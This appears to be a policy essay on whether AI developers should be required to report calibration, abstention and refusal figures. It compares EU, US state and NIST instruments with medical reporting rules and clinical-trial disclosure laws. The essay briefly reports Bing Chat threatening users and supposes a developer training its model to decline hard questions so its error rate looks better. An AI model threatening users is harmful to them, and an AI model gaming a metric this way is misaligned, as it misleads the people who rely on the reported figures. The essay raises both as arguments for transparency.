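Neither the network's guide nor the Canadian post advises evaluators to report the model's calibration. A report that follows their advice could therefore leave the insurer's staff unable to tell whether to trust an answer marked "97%".

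The Canadian post gives refusals as an example of measurement error. A language model that counts refusals may systematically misclassify answers, so people should check a sample, and the report should say how much they checked. The post recommends giving the public, trusted bodies and developers different amounts of detail, as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do. It also recommends withholding a large part of each test set to keep it out of training data.

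ISED expects evaluators to use standard reporting templates more, but warns that rigid templates could encourage companies to game them. A template with an optional calibration section would reduce that risk, though developers with poor calibration results could then leave it blank.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | Calibration | Abstentions and refusals | Provenance |
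|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to business customers; full file to authorities on request | Not named | Not named | Version, test data, methods, signed test reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer to the AI Office on request; a shorter account to companies that build on the model | Not named | Not named | Testing process; also criteria and metrics for models with systemic risk |
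| EU code, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Signatory to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Not named | Comparison of risks with safeguards and with full elicitation | Scoring, elicitation, sample answers, evaluators' access and resources |
| California, SB 53 | Large developer to the public | Not named | Not named | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developer to the public and the state | Not named | Not named | Appears close to California's |
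| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Large developer; independent audits from 2028 | No known duty | No known duty | Audits could check it |
| US pre-release framework (voluntary) | Developer to the federal government | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft (voluntary) | Any evaluator to its readers | Not covered | No dedicated practice | Settings, trials, results for each question, transcripts |
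| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science guide (voluntary) | Outside evaluator to its readers | Only the grader's | Safeguards on or off; search for refusals | Version, host, prompts, settings, logs |
| ISED post (voluntary) | Any evaluator to its readers | Not named | Human checks on automated refusal counts | Version, settings, grader, conflicts of interest |

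### Where a bare score would be enough

California's wording lets developers leave out the most. Suppose a large developer writes: "We tested the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. It scored 30%, below our limit of 50%. No outside evaluators took part." These sentences summarize an assessment, give its result and state how far outsiders were involved. But a reader would not learn from them if the model had refused half the questions or had scored 70% without refusals.

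The ban on misleading statements might apply if the developer knew about the 70% and presented the 30% as proof that the model lacked the knowledge. But the 30% is accurate, and the developer could argue that it was describing, in good faith, the product as sold. It is unclear how a court would treat an accurate but incomplete score.

In the EU, a list of benchmark names and scores could arguably count as "the results of its evaluation" for a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The developer would still have to describe its testing process, and the AI Office can ask for more information. For a high-risk system, a single accuracy figure could satisfy the duty to declare an accuracy level and metric, although the authorities could also examine the signed test reports in the technical file. A bare score would clearly not satisfy the EU code, because signatories must explain how they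 obtained it.

None of these laws entitles the insurer to a calibration figure or an abstention rate for a chatbot that explains its policies. The insurer can ask for these figures in its purchase contract, or run the tests itself if the developer's terms allow. The US government is also trying to use its position as a customer. NIST has announced an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation when the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, buys AI for a federal service called USAi.

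## Should this reporting be compulsory?

A large insurer can require calibration figures and abstention counts in its purchase contract. Most customers can't, so the question is whether a law should make developers publish them. Few of the researchers behind these measures call for such a law. Ravikumar would make calibration metrics "compulsory" in benchmarks, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would rely on the reviewers of research papers.

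Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest legal argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They want governments to make developers document their most powerful systems, and they list 15 measures, including internal and outside risk assessments. None of the 15 mentions calibration or abstention, so applying their argument to those figures goes beyond what they wrote.

### Why developers leave figures out

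Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence about a risk can justify delaying a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason not to delay a process rule, because the rule would supply the missing evidence.

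They doubt that companies will supply this information voluntarily. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of the choices that had caused them. That is only one case, but companies in general have a legal incentive not to document their products' flaws. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help someone suing them. A developer that measures its model's overconfidence on medical questions creates the same kind of document. Unless the developer is required to measure it, not doing so can be safer in court.

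Economists have an argument that no law is needed. Suppose four developers have error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and buyers assume that any developer that doesn't publish its rate has the average, 12.5%. The two best developers gain by publishing. Buyers then assume a rate of 17.5% for the other two, so the developer at 15% publishes as well, and buyers can work out who is worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It works only if buyers notice when a developer doesn't publish, trust the figures and can compare them. The review that found no calibration figures for nine model families suggests that these conditions don't hold for AI.

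Voluntary reporting also varies widely, even within one company. Staufer and colleagues scored four documents that Google DeepMind published in 2024 on how fully they described the evaluations. The average scores were 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2. OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 but appears to have stopped doing so by GPT-5.5.

If a developer reports its errors before its rivals do, they can quote the figures against it. Requiring every developer to report would remove that disadvantage. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the related argument in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that compulsory reporting of safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. But even if everyone publishes abstention rates, a model that abstains will still rank lower on leaderboards that rank by accuracy. Anthropic and OpenAI have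 already published counts of wrong answers and abstentions, so the disadvantage can't be prohibitive.

Outsiders also can't check a score reported on its own, which is a reason to require the settings and the result for each question. But a legal duty to report these wouldn't guarantee that they are accurate. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete report is difficult to verify, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Developers would also have to let outsiders repeat the tests, which some of their terms of service now forbid.

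### Objections to a legal duty

One objection to compulsory reporting is that the measures are unsettled. After an international meeting of government AI institutes in San Diego, UK AISI wrote that evaluators had not yet agreed on best practice for testing whole AI systems, as opposed to models. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed and sorted published recommendations on evaluation, but they say the result is not a finished standard. It is meant for a later Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions until their views converge.

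A law that required one particular calibration measure could do harm by rewarding improvements that don't help users. In Grimbly's study of African languages, recalibration greatly improved the ECE but didn't let the models safely answer any more questions. This objection is much weaker against requiring counts of correct, wrong, abstained and refused answers. Evaluators disagree about how to weigh those counts and how to grade some borderline replies, but they can publish the counts and their grading rules without resolving either disagreement.

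Required figures can also become targets, as happened after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that providers responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. An AI developer judged on its error rate could do something similar by training its model to decline hard questions. Requiring it to report coverage next to the error rate would expose this. Testing on questions the developer has never seen, and making it disclose which metrics it used in training, would help with other forms of gaming.

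The objection that reporting is too burdensome is hardest to answer for small developers. Staufer and colleagues warn that thorough reporting takes time from evaluators who often have little of it, especially at smaller organizations. If a full report cost $100,000, that would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $1 million. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed publicly to even the most burdensome measures on their list. Those commitments don't show that a five-person company could manage the same measures, or that volunteers who release open models could, although outsiders can test those models themselves and supply some of the missing figures.

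Companies may also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Rivals could learn little about how a developer built its model from an abstention rate, but more from the prompts, tools and harness behind a score. Kolt and colleagues propose sending commercially sensitive information only to the government. Hazardous details of tests for dangerous capabilities need separate treatment, whether or not they are commercially sensitive.

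Casper and colleagues also consider the fear that documentation will lead to stricter laws. They concede that it might, but argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to act. They see no good reason to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising for a service, if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a much stricter test to other compelled statements.

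Technology companies have won two cases on this ground in the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled against parts of a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, reasoning that the law probably forced companies to express views on contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that online services write assessments of how their products might harm children. Those assessments would have gone only to state officials, on request, so sending a report only to a regulator doesn't remove the objection.

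In 2022, another appeals court let Florida require platforms to publish their content rules but blocked a requirement to explain each removal in detail. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for reasons that had little to do with disclosure, so the 2022 ruling is only a rough guide.

The closest AI case concerns a California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

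Lawmakers would run less legal risk by requiring developers to report results than by requiring opinions about them. A count of wrong answers on a named test seems closer to Zauderer's "purely factual" category than an essay on a model's dangers. A calibration figure is probably factual too, but a developer could argue that a disputed metric gives a misleading impression of its product.

### TRIPOD+AI and voluntary reporting in medicine

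Medical researchers publish many models that predict a patient's risk of, say, a heart attack within ten years. Calibration matters for these models because a doctor may prescribe a drug to anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. The TRIPOD checklist, published in 2015, listed what authors should report about such models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a 27-item version that also covers machine learning. Under the new version, authors should name their performance measures, such as calibration, and report results with confidence intervals. Some journals ask for a completed checklist, but no law requires one.

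Studies of the 2015 version found little sign that it changed behavior:

- Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement: a preliminary pre-post analysis*, compared 70 articles from before and after its publication. On average the articles reported 74% of the items before and 76% after, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, examined 152 studies. The median study met 38.7% of the applicable items.
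- Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with an older statistical method, logistic regression. In 79% of them, the researchers didn't address calibration at all.

The studies scored different sets of articles in different ways, so the 74% and the 38.7% aren't comparable. They also didn't measure adherence to TRIPOD+AI itself. But they suggest that a good checklist won't be enough. They also make it less likely that calibration figures are missing mainly because the measures are unsettled, since medical statisticians had been recommending calibration plots for years.

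### The US rule on predictive tools in health records

The United States made this kind of reporting compulsory for some medical software but is now withdrawing the requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. According to HHS, certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals. In December 2023, ONC finalized the HTI-1 rule, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

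From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to report how they validated the tool and how well it performed, but the rule didn't require a particular metric, such as calibration.

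In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model cards. California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the plan, summarizes ONC's four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information.
- The expected savings and benefits hadn't appeared.
- Other technology companies in healthcare didn't face the same duty, which made oversight inconsistent.
- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

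ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes ONC as saying it had no public evidence that the cards had improved patient care, for example by leading anyone to remove a faulty algorithm.

In its letter, California responds with evidence of demand for transparency. The state had been investigating hospitals' use of commercial decision tools since 2022. Many hospitals told it that they relied on vendors' word that the tools were unbiased and knew little about how vendors built them. California also cites the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. About 90% of the more than 150 responses the coalition collected from its members rated AI transparency as important. The coalition later used its own model cards in 36 health systems. California concluded that if some clinicians struggled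 with the cards, ONC should improve them.

Neither side's evidence settles whether the cards worked. People who call transparency important may still never open a card, and California doesn't show that a card changed a purchase or protected a patient. ONC proposed the repeal less than a year after the duty began, and a lack of public evidence does little to show that nobody used the cards.

ONC dropped the model cards completely in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, although it retreated on much of its original plan and removed 14 certification criteria instead of 34. The rule appeared on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirement formally remains for a few more weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT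 Compliance*, adds that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) agrees with ONC that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but argues that clinicians were never the main readers and that the hospital committees that buy, approve and monitor software needed the cards more. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some made the same point. Similarly, experts told Staufer and colleagues that other evaluators use evaluation reports on language models more than policymakers do. A compulsory report should therefore have a named reader, and the regulator should find out whether that reader uses it.

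A card can mislead even careful readers if the vendor supplies all its figures. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large maker of health record software, on patients at a Michigan hospital system. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they tested, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A card carrying Epic's figures would have looked reassuring, and a hospital would have needed to test the model on its own patients to find the problem.

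### Compulsory reporting of clinical trials

Drug trials provide the strongest evidence that companies omit unflattering results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, which were negative or doubtful, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative or doubtful. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

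A US law passed in 2007 requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, usually within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of them on time and for 64% by the time of the study. By then the government had never fined anyone for failing to report, although the law allowed large daily penalties.

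Sponsors that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few, and companies complied more often than universities and other nonprofits. This supports the concern about small organizations, which may lack staff for the paperwork. It also suggests that large AI developers could comply without much difficulty.

Journals now seem to report unfavorable trials more honestly. In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues found that journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials of four newer antidepressants, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The sample included only 15 negative trials. Journals had also tightened their own rules in the same period, so the law can't account for all of the improvement.

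Compulsion therefore looks better than TRIPOD's voluntary approach, but by less than its supporters might hope. The comparison between trials and language models is also loose. A trial has a registration number and a known end date, so a missing result is easy to spot. Nobody can count a language model's missing calibration tests unless the law specifies which models and uses need them.

### Narrower designs

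Lawmakers don't have to choose between a full public duty and none. Each of these designs meets some of the objections:

| Design | What it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Comply or explain: publish each item or give a reason for omitting it | Unsettled measures; cases where a figure makes no sense | Empty explanations |
| Report to a regulator only | Trade secrets and hazardous details | Buyers and users still lack the figures |
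| Limit the duty to large developers or high-stakes uses | Costs for small and open developers | Risky products outside the limit |
| Fix the items but leave the metric open | A law that freezes a poor measure | Developers can choose the most flattering metric |

British listed companies have followed a comply-or-explain code on corporate governance since the 1990s. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, found that companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations, and sometimes none. A similar code for AI reporting would need to reject reasons such as "not relevant to our product", but a developer could reasonably write that its model produces only long reports, for which no accepted calibration measure exists. Readers would at least be told that the figure was missing, which they now have to discover for themselves.

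Kolt and colleagues have the most detailed plan for reporting to a regulator. Under their proposal, only the government would see information about training runs and planned uses. Information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only those that submit reports themselves, which gives companies a reason to join. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the plan partly reflects a developer's view of what it could accept. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since a technique that makes a model safer may also be commercially valuable. The agency would need secure systems, technical staff, legal power and independence, a combination they say governments still have to build.

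The antidepressant trials show the main weakness of this approach, because the FDA had the results while doctors were reading something different. A pilot in Medicare, the US health program for older people, suggests that the problem persists. Six companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the pilot's first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six without announcing it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't (22 / 38). The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

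Thresholds based on size are simple to apply. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power and cost are poor guides to risk, but think this matters little for a process rule, since the worst outcome is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. But a size threshold can also leave out small models that could harm people, such as a distilled model that screens insurance claims. A threshold based on use would catch that model, but it needs careful boundaries. HTI-1 applied to certified health record software but not to other AI products in healthcare, and ONC then cited this inconsistency as a reason for repeal.

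If the law leaves the metric open, a developer whose model gives calibrated confidence figures that poorly separate right answers from wrong ones can publish the ECE and omit the AUROC. Requiring the raw results as well would fix this. For each question, the developer would publish an anonymous number, the model's confidence, the grade and whether the model abstained or refused. Readers could then compute any measure they liked, including ones that don't exist yet, and the questions could stay secret. Publishing these results wouldn't fix a poor choice of questions or a false entry, so an outside evaluator would still need to repeat a sample of the tests.

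These designs can be combined. A law could require large developers, and anyone selling a model for a listed high-stakes use, to publish the answer counts and a provenance record. It could put calibration on a comply-or-explain basis, with the raw results attached, and have hazardous or commercially sensitive details sent to a regulator. Small developers outside the listed uses would have no reporting duties. Experience with the trial law suggests adding penalties that the regulator actually uses and a public list of overdue reports. Experience with HTI-1 suggests deciding at the start how to measure whether buyers read the reports, and allowing more than a year before judging the result.
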